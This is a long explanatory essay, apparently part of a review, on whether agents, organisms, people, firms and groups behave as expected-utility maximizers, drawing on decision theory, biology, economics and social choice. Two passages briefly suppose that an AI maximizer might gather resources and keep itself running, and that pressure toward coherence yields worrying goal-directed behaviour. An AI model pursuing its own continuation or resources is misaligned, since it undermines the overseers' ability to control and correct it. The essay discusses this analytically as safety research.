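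Petersen also argues that the agent keeps the gaps in its preferences, and compares it to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off for the water. A critic commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that the agent still completes its preferences, only now at the first step. Both may be right. If an agent picks one long plan arbitrarily and sticks to it, people who meet it later may be unable to tell it from a maximizer.

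### An axiom without a money pump

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) finds a simpler flaw in the first premise: nobody has produced a money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent won't trade away safety from some disaster at any price. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of the disaster, and just as readily to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. This isn't a sure loss, though it looks foolish, because the agent gets something it wants each time.

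This gap in the argument is less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent that breaks only continuity can still be a kind of maximizer. Such an agent first makes the disaster as unlikely as possible and uses its other values only to break ties. Bales mentions that mathematicians have had formal models of such agents since the 1950s. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recommends giving AI systems values ranked in this way, along with incomplete preferences.

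### Do capable agents avoid sure losses?

Bales also doubts the second premise, arguing that the drawbacks of complete protection against money pumps would probably outweigh the benefits. The premise does have some support. Engineers work hard to make AI systems competent, weaker systems lose out in the market, and AI increasingly helps to improve AI. If falling for money pumps makes a system less competent, these pressures should tend to remove the weakness.

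A money pump works only if somebody knows the agent's odd preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. An agent with perfectly coherent preferences can still fall for a fraud, give in to a threat, or lose money to investors who understand the stock market better. Developers might protect an agent more by teaching it about the stock market than by making its preferences coherent. Exact maximization also takes an impossible amount of computation unless the agent's picture of the world is very coarse. A more intelligent agent draws finer distinctions, which gives it more preferences to keep consistent. Bales adds that company boards operate in ruthlessly competitive markets even though they decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences.

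However, an agent can waste resources even if nobody is trying to exploit it. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who cares only about the number of lives that his budget saves. Suppose he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one life, but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three. Buying the machine instead would have saved two more lives for $900,000 less. To avoid such waste, he has to act as if a life had the same price in every purchase, at least when the purchases are small compared with his budget.

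Wentworth and Lorell prove a similar result, without using trades, in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). For example, a robot might be able to go to any room at any time and care only about which room it is in at midnight. If it always stays where it is, its behavior can be optimal only if it values all the rooms equally. If it liked the kitchen best, it would do better to go there whenever it started elsewhere. The theorem assumes that the robot always knows where it is and what each move will do, and the proof doesn't work if the robot is unsure of its location.

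These examples answer the objection that real agents seldom meet anyone who wants to pump them for money, but not the objection about cost. If the administrator spent two million dollars on consultants to find the perfect budget, he might save fewer lives than with a rough one. Bales accepts a weaker premise that the effort put into building capable AI will push it toward avoiding such losses, especially in situations it often faces or where exploitation is a serious risk.

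### Pressure toward coherence

Katja Grace of AI Impacts had defended a similar position in 2021, in reply to Shah. She thinks agents have an incentive to move toward coherence but may not reach it. An agent may notice that its preferences conflict and revise them, its makers may revise them, or more coherent rivals may outcompete it.

Grace gives the example of an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for five dollars a week. It then upgrades to a seven-dollar membership that adds morning classes, and finally takes a one-dollar discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays six dollars a week and can't attend the morning classes. If the program has a wish to save the user money and a wish to get a good membership, and weighs them differently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could invent a utility function that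 this sequence maximizes.

She also expects such changes to leave an agent with much the same goals as before, which it would pursue with less waste. Suppose an agent sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen. It will probably settle on a fixed rate of about twelve, and is very unlikely to start caring about one particular sequence of trades. If Grace is right, pressure toward coherence also pushes agents toward the ordinary kind of goal-directed behavior that worries safety researchers.

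It is unclear how strong the pressure is. AI Impacts lists roughly four conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, see the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. Humans often fail to do this. Grace notes that after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, people still violate expected utility theory in the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of choices between gambles. She adds that this may be a poor guide to computers, which have done other things far faster than evolution did.

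Competition can push agents toward maximizing even if they never notice that their preferences are circular. *Math for AI safety*, a survey from September 2026, argues that agents with circular preferences will grow poorer as they trade, so over time competition may favor agents that are well described as maximizers, even if nobody designed them that way.

The competitive argument is plausible for circular preferences, if agents actually encounter trades that exploit those preferences. It is much weaker for incomplete preferences. An agent that follows Thornley's or Petersen's rule doesn't lose money to its rivals, so it isn't obvious how competition would eliminate it.

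### What a coherent agent would want

A fully coherent AI system could still want almost anything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with three pizza toppings, which a diner can rank in six ways. Any of these rankings would keep the diner from paying for a series of trades that ends with the original topping, and none is more coherent than the others. The theorem likewise shows that a utility function exists but gives no reason to prefer one function over another.

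Even an agent that falls for a money pump can count as coherent, like Shah's twitching creature. Bales points out that an agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana, then a carrot, then an apple again may have wanted each one at a different moment. Wentworth and Lorell rule this out by assuming that an agent cares only about how things stand at the end. Bales suggests narrowing down what an AI might care about by looking for clues in how developers train current systems, or by arguing that capable agents will probably have fairly simple utility functions.

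Predicting danger requires more specific assumptions. Bales gives the example of an agent that gets one unit of utility for every game of chess it wins, anywhere and at any time, with no upper limit. Such an agent might have reason to gather resources and keep running for as long as possible. An agent that cares only about winning this afternoon's game has far less reason to do either, yet both agents satisfy all four axioms. Bales suspects that knowing enough about an AI's goals to tell which kind of agent it was might be more useful than knowing that it maximizes expected utility.

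## Evolution, animals and people as maximizers

Biologists and economists described living things as maximizers long before anyone worried about AI. Biologists often say that animals maximize their fitness, which is roughly the number of offspring they have in a lifetime. But an animal can behave as if it maximizes offspring without wanting offspring. So in each case we need to know which value the creature appears to maximize, and whether it searches for ways to increase that value or merely descends from creatures that scored high on it.

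### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection has no foresight. If animals with a certain gene leave more offspring than the others, the gene becomes more common. The biologist Alan Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, starts from an equation that George Price published in 1970. If parents pass on their genes fairly, it simplifies to

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{p} = \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, p_i)$$

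Here $w_i$ is the number of offspring of animal $i$, $p_i$ is the frequency of the gene in that animal, and $\bar{w}$ and $\bar{p}$ are the population averages. The covariance on the right is positive if animals with more of the gene tend to have more offspring. Suppose two of four animals carry the gene and have three offspring each, the other two have one each, and all offspring are copies of their parent. The average number of offspring is 2 and the covariance is 0.5, so the gene's frequency rises by 0.25, from 50% to 75%.

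This equation contains no goals. To connect it to animals that seem to have a purpose, Grafen sets up a separate problem of finding the body and behavior with the highest fitness among those open to an animal. He then proves links between the equation and this problem. For example, if every animal already has the best available body and behavior, selection has no differences in fitness to act on, and no available alternative would spread.

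Many mathematicians have denied that selection maximizes fitness, but Grafen thinks they were denying a different claim, that selection maximizes the average fitness of a population. That average can fall even when each individual does the best it can, given what the others do. For example, a tree that outgrows its neighbors gets more light, but if they all grow taller, none gets more light and each has spent energy that could have gone into seeds.

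The number of an animal's own offspring is also the wrong quantity for social species, since a sterile termite worker has none. In 1964, William Hamilton proposed inclusive fitness, which adds an animal's effects on its relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. A gene for helping spreads if $rb > c$, where $c$ is the number of offspring the helper gives up, $b$ is the number its relatives gain, and $r$ is their relatedness. For full siblings, $r$ is one half, so a gene for giving up one offspring to help them spreads if they gain more than two. Grafen's *Optimization of inclusive fitness* (2006) extends his argument to this quantity and concludes that selection tends to produce organisms that act as if they were maximizing it.

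Biologists still disagree about what to count. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, argue that selection can maximize a quantity only if the organism controls it and genes that increase it spread. They reject a rival measure that also includes the help an animal receives from others. Suppose a gene leads animals to give up two offspring so that their siblings can have three more. The gene would die out, because a sibling's offspring count half as much as the animal's own, and half of 3 is less than 2. The rival measure counts the help both when an animal gives it and when it receives it, which raises the total to 3 and makes the gene seem beneficial. The measure's inventors, Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions, have a correction for this, but Wild and West reply that the corrected measure just gives the same predictions as inclusive fitness.

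Grafen's proof assumes that the effects of different animals' actions on one animal's offspring simply add together, which he admits is often unrealistic. It also assumes that an animal's fitness doesn't depend on how common its traits are. In *Formal Darwinism*, Sarkar doubts that selection maximizes anything close to fitness when this second assumption fails.

In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch discusses a problem that arises even when both assumptions hold. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects a person against malaria, but two copies cause a serious anemia. If everyone in a population has exactly one copy, the best form available, then on average a quarter of their children will have two copies and a quarter will have none. The population can't stay at the optimum, and selection will instead keep it at a stable mixture that includes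 many people who are worse off.

In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) accept most of these technical points. They defend inclusive fitness because it lets biologists predict, for example, how much food a cub should leave for its sibling, without knowing which genes are involved. That seems a reasonable defense of inclusive fitness as a rule of thumb, but it doesn't show that evolution always produces maximizers.

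### Carrying out adaptations

Even where the rule of thumb works, it describes what animals do, and we can infer little from it about what they want. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argue that biologists often mistake a "goal" of evolution for a goal of the organism. In their view, an animal carries out adaptations, which are traits that evolved because they helped its ancestors reproduce. Whether those traits still help depends on how closely the present resembles the past. For example, a hedgehog rolls into a ball when it meets danger, which helps protect it from foxes but not from cars.

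Human taste is another example. *Adaptation executors* points out that if our taste buds maximized fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. They don't, because our ancestors were short of calories and evolution is too slow to have adapted our tastes to modern diets.

A chess program also just carries out instructions, and it maximizes its chance of winning by doing so. But a program that looks ahead adapts to new rules, while the hedgehog still rolls into a ball in front of cars. The hedgehog's ancestors survived because they rolled up, and there is no sign that it compares ways of having more descendants.

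Grafen therefore disagrees with Tooby and Cosmides less than it seems. To solve Grafen's optimization problem, an animal would need correct expectations about its surroundings. Selection can supply something like those expectations as long as the surroundings stay the same. When they change, the same animal may no longer behave like a fitness maximizer.

People do search and plan, but mostly for things other than fitness, which is what evolution selected their ancestors for. For example, a couple who use contraception may plan carefully for a comfortable life without children.

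### When too much is as bad as too little

Much of what an animal needs is good only in the right amount. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps an internal quantity, such as temperature, within a narrow range. A healthy person who hasn't eaten for several hours has roughly 70 to 100 milligrams of sugar per deciliter of blood. If the level falls far below that, the person becomes confused and may lose consciousness. If it stays far above that for years, it damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. After a meal, the pancreas releases insulin, which makes tissues take up sugar. Between meals, it releases glucagon, which makes the liver put sugar back into the blood.

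We can describe this as maximizing, with a utility function that peaks in the middle. A crude version is

$$U(g) = -(g - 85)^2$$

where $g$ is the blood sugar level. A level of 85 scores 0, while 55 and 115 both score −900. Doubling the ideal amount, to 170, scores −7,225. A maximizer of this function would have no use for more sugar than the ideal amount, unlike the paperclip maximizer, which always has a use for another paperclip.

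A body must also keep several such quantities in range at once, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. A comfortable temperature won't save someone dying of thirst. Unlike an agent that maximizes a single ever-growing total, an animal therefore has a reason to switch between activities, such as drinking for a while and then looking for shade.

The pancreas only reacts to the blood, but Tooby and Cosmides note that some psychological mechanisms seek goals. These mechanisms use feedback to guide behavior until the world matches a state that the mind represents. A cold person, for example, will look for a coat, close a window or light a fire, and will usually stop once she is warm. But a goal with a natural limit, such as warmth, doesn't always lead to limited demands on the world. If she worries about next winter, she may store far more firewood than she can burn tonight.

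### Good enough

The economist's rational person has no such natural stopping point and always takes the best option. Herbert Simon thought real people couldn't do this even if they wanted to. A chess player with about 30 legal moves per turn faces about 810,000 possible sequences after two moves by each side, and no human can examine them all. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon proposed that people instead divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, look at options one at a time, and stop when they find a satisfactory one.

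In Simon's 1955 example, someone is selling a house. To find the best possible rule for accepting an offer, the seller would need to know how likely every future offer is. It is much easier to decide that $15,000 is enough and take the first offer that reaches it. The seller will raise this threshold if good offers come easily and lower it if none come. Simon called people who choose this way satisficers, and some AI researchers have borrowed the idea as a design for safer systems.

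An economist might reply that the seller is still maximizing, but is maximizing the gain minus the cost of searching. On this view, the seller stops looking when another week's search would cost more than it is likely to bring in. But the seller has to estimate what another week would bring, and working out how much effort to put into that estimate is another maximization problem. At some point people have to stop calculating without having worked out whether that is the best point to stop.

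In 2002, the psychologist Barry Schwartz and colleagues turned Simon's distinction into a personality test. In *Maximizing versus satisficing*, they asked people how far they agreed with 13 statements, such as that they never settle for second best or often find it hard to shop for a gift for a friend. In seven samples, people with high scores tended to be less happy, optimistic and satisfied with their lives, and more prone to depression and regret. *Doing better but feeling worse* (2006), a study of graduating students by Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Schwartz, found that high scorers got jobs with starting salaries about 20% higher but were less satisfied with those jobs.

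These are correlations, and unhappy people may simply be more inclined to keep looking. Critics also questioned what the test measures. In 2008, Gergana Nenkov and colleagues found that it mixes high standards, a habit of searching through alternatives, and difficulty in deciding. The same year, Dalia Diab and colleagues, in *Are maximizers really unhappy?*, built a new scale focused on wanting the best. Scores on it did not correlate with life satisfaction.

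The criticism matters if we want to learn about maximizer agents from these people. An ideal maximizer has no trouble choosing a gift and feels no regret, so a person who agonizes for a week over a small purchase may be a poor example of one.

### Double or nothing

Some people try to maximize on principle. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and act on the ways to do the most good, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of its best-known supporters. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary bet with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Cowen asked whether he would play, and then keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided the new Earths were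 in separate universes, so that a copy doubled the value.

Each round multiplies the average number of Earths by $0.51 \times 2 = 1.02$. After $n$ rounds, the average is $1.02^n$, but the chance that anything is left is only $0.51^n$.

| Rounds | Average number of Earths | Chance that anything is left | Earths if every round is won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 |
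| 100 | 7.2 | About 6 in $10^{30}$ | About $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ |

After 100 rounds, the average is about 7.2 times the original stake, but it comes entirely from an outcome that almost certainly won't happen. The player can't count on getting the average in the long run, because one loss ends the game. Each further round increases the average by 2%, so a maximizer of the expected number of Earths always plays again, and it is certain to lose everything if it never stops.

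The obvious reply is that the player should be risk-averse. If the player's utility is the square root of the number of Earths, they refuse the bet, because keeping one Earth has a utility of 1 and the bet has an expected utility of $0.51 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.72$. Gamblers who can choose their stakes often use the Kelly rule, which maximizes the average logarithm of their wealth. For an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning, the Kelly stake is only 2% of their money. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* reports that most people seem to prefer between a fifth and a half of the Kelly stake, and treats an appetite for risk as a preference like any other.

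Diminishing returns make sense for money, as in Bernoulli's lottery, but it is harder to see why they should apply to people. If the people on the second Earth matter as much as those on the first, two Earths seem worth exactly twice as much as one. This is why Bankman-Fried felt strongly that a utilitarian should be neutral about risk. Someone who rejects the bet has to either deny that value adds up this way or hold that a good average doesn't justify a near-certain catastrophe. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory of the second kind, which lets an agent give the worst outcomes extra weight without valuing the good ones less.

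FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for defrauding its customers (Confino, 2024, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*). According to Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024), the judge brought up his willingness to bet the existence of life on Earth on a coin flip. The judge also noted that the money was not Bankman-Fried's to use. His philosophy may have made him more willing to gamble, but many people have committed fraud without such a philosophy, so his case is weak evidence about what maximizing does to people.

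### Pascal's mugging

A maximizer can run into similar trouble with a single bet if the prize is large enough. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. In the dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with a huge reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the offer to 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life.

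Suppose Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger will keep his word. The offer is then worth 1,000 happy days on average, far more than the wallet. If Pascal lowers his estimate, the mugger can easily raise his offer. If Pascal is risk-averse and values happy days by the square root of their number, the mugger only has to offer more of them. And if Pascal has to take every such possibility into account, his expected-value sums may not converge, which would leave him unable to compare any two actions.

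One way out is to cap the utility function. Suppose that $x$ Earths have a utility of

$$U(x) = \frac{x}{x + 1000}$$

which gets closer and closer to 1 but never reaches it. A one-in-a-quadrillion chance of anything is then worth less than a quadrillionth, and the mugger gets nowhere. But the cap does less about the double-or-nothing bet than one might hope. A player with this function still accepts the bet at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 Earths and refuses only at 32. The chance of getting that far is about 3%. The cap also has an odd moral cost, because a second million Earths would count for only half as much as the very first one.

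The economist Robin Hanson suggested changing the probabilities instead. Few people can ever decide the fate of an enormous number of others, so the more lives the mugger claims to control, the less we should believe him. If our belief falls as fast as the number rises, a bigger promise gains him nothing. Yudkowsky objected that someone who followed this rule strictly would have to keep rejecting such claims even after seeing overwhelming evidence for them.

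### Doubts about the value itself

All these replies assume that the maximizer has the right value and only needs to handle risk better. Holden Karnofsky, who at the time helped run a large funder of effective altruist projects, thought that choosing the wrong value was the more serious problem. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022), he argues that maximizing one thing means being willing to sacrifice everything else for it, which is a terrible idea unless we are sure we have chosen the right thing. Effective altruists want to do the most good, but they can't define or measure good precisely and disagree deeply about what it is. He thought that most of them avoided the danger through moderation and good judgment, and that the ideas themselves offered little protection. FTX collapsed about two months later, and Karnofsky then wrote that he was more worried and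 would now be less reassuring.

A defender of maximizing can reply that doubts about values belong in the calculation. Suppose a fundraiser could bring in more money by lying. She is 90% confident that only the results matter, in which case the lie would do one unit of good. But she gives a 10% chance to the view that lying is seriously wrong and this lie would be as bad as losing 20 units of good. The expected value of lying is $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 20 = -1.1$, so she tells the truth.

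This is a sensible way to account for her doubt, but the answer depends on the number 20. If the lie were only as bad as losing 5 units, the total would be 0.4 and she should lie. The calculation needs a common scale for the two moral views, and nobody knows how to construct one. As in Pascal's mugging, a view on which a single lie is worse than any number of deaths would determine every such choice, however little she believed it.

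## Firms, markets and groups of agents as maximizers

A group needs a common scale to combine its members' wishes, much as a person does to weigh two moral views. Economists mostly avoided this problem by assuming that a firm has a single aim, profit. The problem matters for AI because developers now run many agents together. Such a group might behave like a maximizer even if none of its members does, and a group made up entirely of maximizers might not be a maximizer itself.

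### The profit-maximizing firm

In the textbook model, a bakery that can sell any number of loaves at $4 keeps baking until the next loaf would cost more than $4 to make. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) calls such assumptions extreme, because the firm must have full knowledge of its technology and prices.

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian thought that no firm facing an uncertain future could follow a rule of maximizing profit. Suppose one plan has a higher average profit than another but also a greater risk of ruin. Alchian called it nonsensical to ask which plan maximizes profit. A firm that chooses by average profit alone ignores the risk, and a firm that weighs the risk against the profit is maximizing something other than profit.

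He argued that economists could do without the assumption, because competition selects firms by their results. Firms that make money survive and firms that lose money disappear, whatever their managers intended. A firm needs only a positive profit to survive, and it can earn one by doing better than its actual competitors. If every bakery in town wastes flour, the one that wastes the least may thrive.

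Luck can also keep a firm alive for a long time. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, roughly a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would still be playing after a thousand years. So a company's survival for a century is poor evidence that its managers were good at maximizing anything, unless we know how many similar companies failed.

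Economists have drawn opposite lessons from this argument. *One analogy can hide another*, a 2009 history of Alchian's paper, notes that both evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximization admire the paper. In Econlib's summary, the firms that survive are those whose managers came close to maximizing profit, by luck or by design. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, Manne and Zywicki (2014) interpret Alchian as saying that firms cannot really maximize profit, but that markets allow economists to model them as if they did. Alchian's own reasoning supports a weaker claim than Econlib's, since a firm may beat its rivals and still earn far less than the maximum profit.

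Competition can even eliminate profit maximizers. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) modeled firms that have uncertain earnings, pay money out to investors, and go bankrupt if their reserves run out. Profit here is the expected total of all payouts, with later ones counting for less. Each extra dollar in reserve is worth less to the firm than the one before, so a profit maximizer builds its reserves to a certain level and pays out everything above it. Eventually, a long run of losses exhausts those reserves. If the chance of this were 1% a year, the firm would have only a 0.7% chance of lasting 500 years. A firm that pays out less than it earns on average can let its reserves grow without limit, and it has some chance of surviving forever. After enough time, most surviving firms are therefore not profit maximizers.

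Few real markets stay the same long enough to test this, and a real firm in trouble can sometimes raise more money. But the model illustrates that survival and profit are different values, so a process that selects for one need not produce maximizers of the other.

### What real firms pursue

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a firm as a coalition whose members bargain over its goals. For example, the sales department wants full warehouses so it never has to turn a customer away, while the finance department wants less inventory because unsold goods tie up money. Cyert and March thought firms seldom settle such conflicts with one overall calculation, and instead attend to different goals at different times and accept results that are good enough for each department.

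The law also lets companies pursue aims other than profit. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the US Supreme Court said that modern corporate law doesn't require for-profit companies to pursue profit at the expense of everything else. German law gives employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers.

A firm can maximize profit within the limits set by laws and labor agreements, but firms also miss profits that those limits allow. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, through ordinary practices such as tracking stock and recording defects. The owners may well have wanted as much profit as possible but been bad at finding it. In that case the firms were poor maximizers, and predicting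 their behavior by working out the most profitable option would have given the wrong answer.

### A circular vote

A group may also lack a consistent aim, even if each of its members has one. Suppose a board of three has to choose between sites A, B and C for a factory.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

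Members 1 and 3 prefer A to B, members 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and members 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These two-to-one majority preferences form a circle, so the majority has no best option even though every member has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* credits the discovery of this paradox to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785.

Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the outcome. If the board first votes on A against B and then puts the winner against C, it will choose C. Starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with A against C leads to B. The board is also open to a money pump if, for each swap, two members want it enough to have the company pay a small fee.

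In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other voting rule would do better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he required the rule to rank the options without cycles, to work for any combination of member rankings, to respect unanimous preferences, and to rank any two options only by how the members rank those two. Arrow proved that if there are three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all these requirements, which gives the group a consistent aim, but only one member's.

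### Adding up what the members want

Arrow's rules use only the order of each member's preferences. More is possible if the group also takes account of how strong those preferences are, which a utility function records through choices between lotteries. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a theorem about such groups. Suppose that every member has coherent preferences and that the group does too. Suppose also that the group prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one member prefers it and no member objects. Then the group maximizes a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

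$$U_{\text{group}} = w_1 U_1 + w_2 U_2 + \dots + w_n U_n$$

Here $U_i$ is the utility function of member $i$, and $w_i$ is a positive number for how much that member counts.

In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) use an example with fruit to explain why the utilities are added together. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. The group can choose between two coin tosses.

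| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared luck | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Opposite luck | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Neither of them minds which way the group does it, so the group must be indifferent too. If $V$ is the group's utility and two coconuts have a utility of 0, then

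$$\tfrac{1}{2}V(\text{apple, strawberry}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = \tfrac{1}{2}V(\text{apple, coconut}) + \tfrac{1}{2}V(\text{coconut, strawberry})$$

Doubling both sides shows that the value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry equals the value of Ann's apple alone plus the value of Bob's strawberry alone.

The board could use this method to resolve its circular preferences. Suppose each member gives their favorite site a utility of 1 and their least favorite 0, and that member 1 gives B 0.8, member 2 gives C 0.5 and member 3 gives A 0.3. With equal weights, A scores 1.3, B scores 1.8 and C scores 1.5, so the board chooses B. But if member 3 counts double, C wins with 2.5. The choice depends on the weights, which the theorem shows must exist but doesn't specify.

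Both of its main assumptions can be disputed. A group that cares about equality might prefer shared luck, even though Ann and Bob are both indifferent, because opposite luck always gives a coconut to one of them and not the other. Now suppose the group has one banana to give away and thinks it equally good for either of them to have it. Many people would find it fairer to toss a coin than to hand the banana to Ann, but a group with coherent preferences has to be indifferent, because the coin only chooses between two equally good results.

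The members also need to agree about the facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) considers which policies are Pareto optimal for a machine that serves two owners with different beliefs. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other, with each owner judging by their own beliefs. Under such a policy, the machine gives more and more weight to the owner who better predicts what it observes. Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights, and Ana thinks sales have a 90% chance of rising while Ben thinks the chance is 30%. If sales rise, the weights shift in the ratio 0.9 to 0.3, which gives Ana 75% and Ben 25%. In effect, they have bet influence over the machine on their beliefs. The weights stay fixed only if the owners have the same beliefs, as *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) also shows.

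*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that must combine everyone's preferences, and warns that any method other than a weighted sum could lead it to make a choice that is bad for everyone. If one accepts Harsanyi's assumptions, that is a good reason to build such an AI to maximize a weighted sum. But the theorem assumes that the group is coherent, which a board that decides by majority vote may not be, so it isn't evidence that existing groups are maximizers.

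### Committees that need everyone's consent

A group can avoid trading in circles without maximizing anything. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a two-member committee that changes its pizza order only if both members agree. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so they keep whichever topping they already have. Nobody can take the committee's money by leading it through a cycle of trades, because each swap would need the consent of the member who loses by it. No utility function over toppings fits the committee's behavior, because its preferences have a gap like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

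Wentworth shows that a unanimous committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles if the number of options is finite. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, extends Harsanyi's result to groups with such gaps in their preferences. These groups need a set of weightings instead of the single one that a coherent group needs.

Financial markets were Wentworth's main real example. Traders swap only when both sides gain, and it is very hard to make easy money from the market as a whole. But how a market responds to an offer depends on which traders are rich, which depends on what happened earlier. Two markets with the same prices and goods can behave differently if cautious people hold most of the wealth in one and gamblers hold most of it in the other. The market also has no preference between distributions of wealth, because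 the traders who would lose from a change won't agree to it.

In 2023 he changed his mind. His new argument with Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, is partly about two people who share a pizza and can sign contracts. Their utilities are:

| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If they sign a contract in which each gives up that veto, and both swaps go through, they move from mushroom to pepperoni and each gains one unit. Like a single agent's commitment, the contract may have to leave some swaps to chance, but it removes the gaps in the pair's preferences. If members of groups keep finding contracts like this, the groups will tend to become maximizers.

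Wentworth and Lorell challenge economists who deny that a market acts like one big agent, arguing that if the economists are right, someone could get rich by arranging contracts to capture unclaimed gains. But contracts cost money to write and enforce, and with millions of traders the gains may be too small to cover this. Traders may also disagree about which offers are likely to come or how to share the gains. The argument is much more convincing for two partners in a small firm than for the world's stock markets.

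### Order that nobody aims at

Conversely, a group can look like a maximizer even though no member aims at the total. Alchian imagines thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has gasoline stations, so soon the only travelers still moving are on that road. If someone moves the gasoline to another road, the traffic moves there too, even though no traveler has changed course. From the air, the travelers would seem to be looking for gasoline. As with natural selection, the pattern arises because only some travelers can keep going.

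Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder produced a similar result with a simulated market in 1993. Their traders were programs that made random bids and offers. The only restriction was that no program could pay more than a good was worth to it or sell for less than its cost. These markets captured close to 100% of the possible gains from trade, although no program was designed to increase the total gain or its own.

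Such a group can be described as a maximizer, but it doesn't search for the value it seems to maximize. Alchian's travelers would all run out of gasoline if the stations closed, because none of them is looking for another way to get it. A firm's managers, by contrast, can meet, notice that a fuel is running out and look for a substitute.

### A system of AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler applied this kind of reasoning to advanced AI. He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and the development of new services. Together, these services might be able to do anything a superintelligent agent could. He rejected the common assumption that such a collection would behave like a single agent with a utility function.

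Drexler admits that each service might count as a rational agent, but thinks this means very little. A program that acts only once can't make inconsistent choices, so it trivially satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. A translation program may draw on vast knowledge and still have no goals that extend beyond the current sentence. Even services with goals of their own needn't form a single maximizer, because there is no standard way to combine their utilities, and rational agents often end up with worse results for all of them than they could have had. A customer may also want services to work against each other, with one proposing a plan and another looking for its flaws. Treating the two as a single agent would obscure that the customer can consult either one separately.

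*Why Not Subagents?* suggests the reply that services able to make agreements could gain by acting together. Drexler's answer is that many services would be fixed functions, which can't negotiate or adjust their behavior to suit another program. This answer holds for a translator but not for AI agents that exchange messages and remember past dealings. He concedes that people could combine services into a powerful agent, and that agent-like behavior could emerge without anyone intending it.

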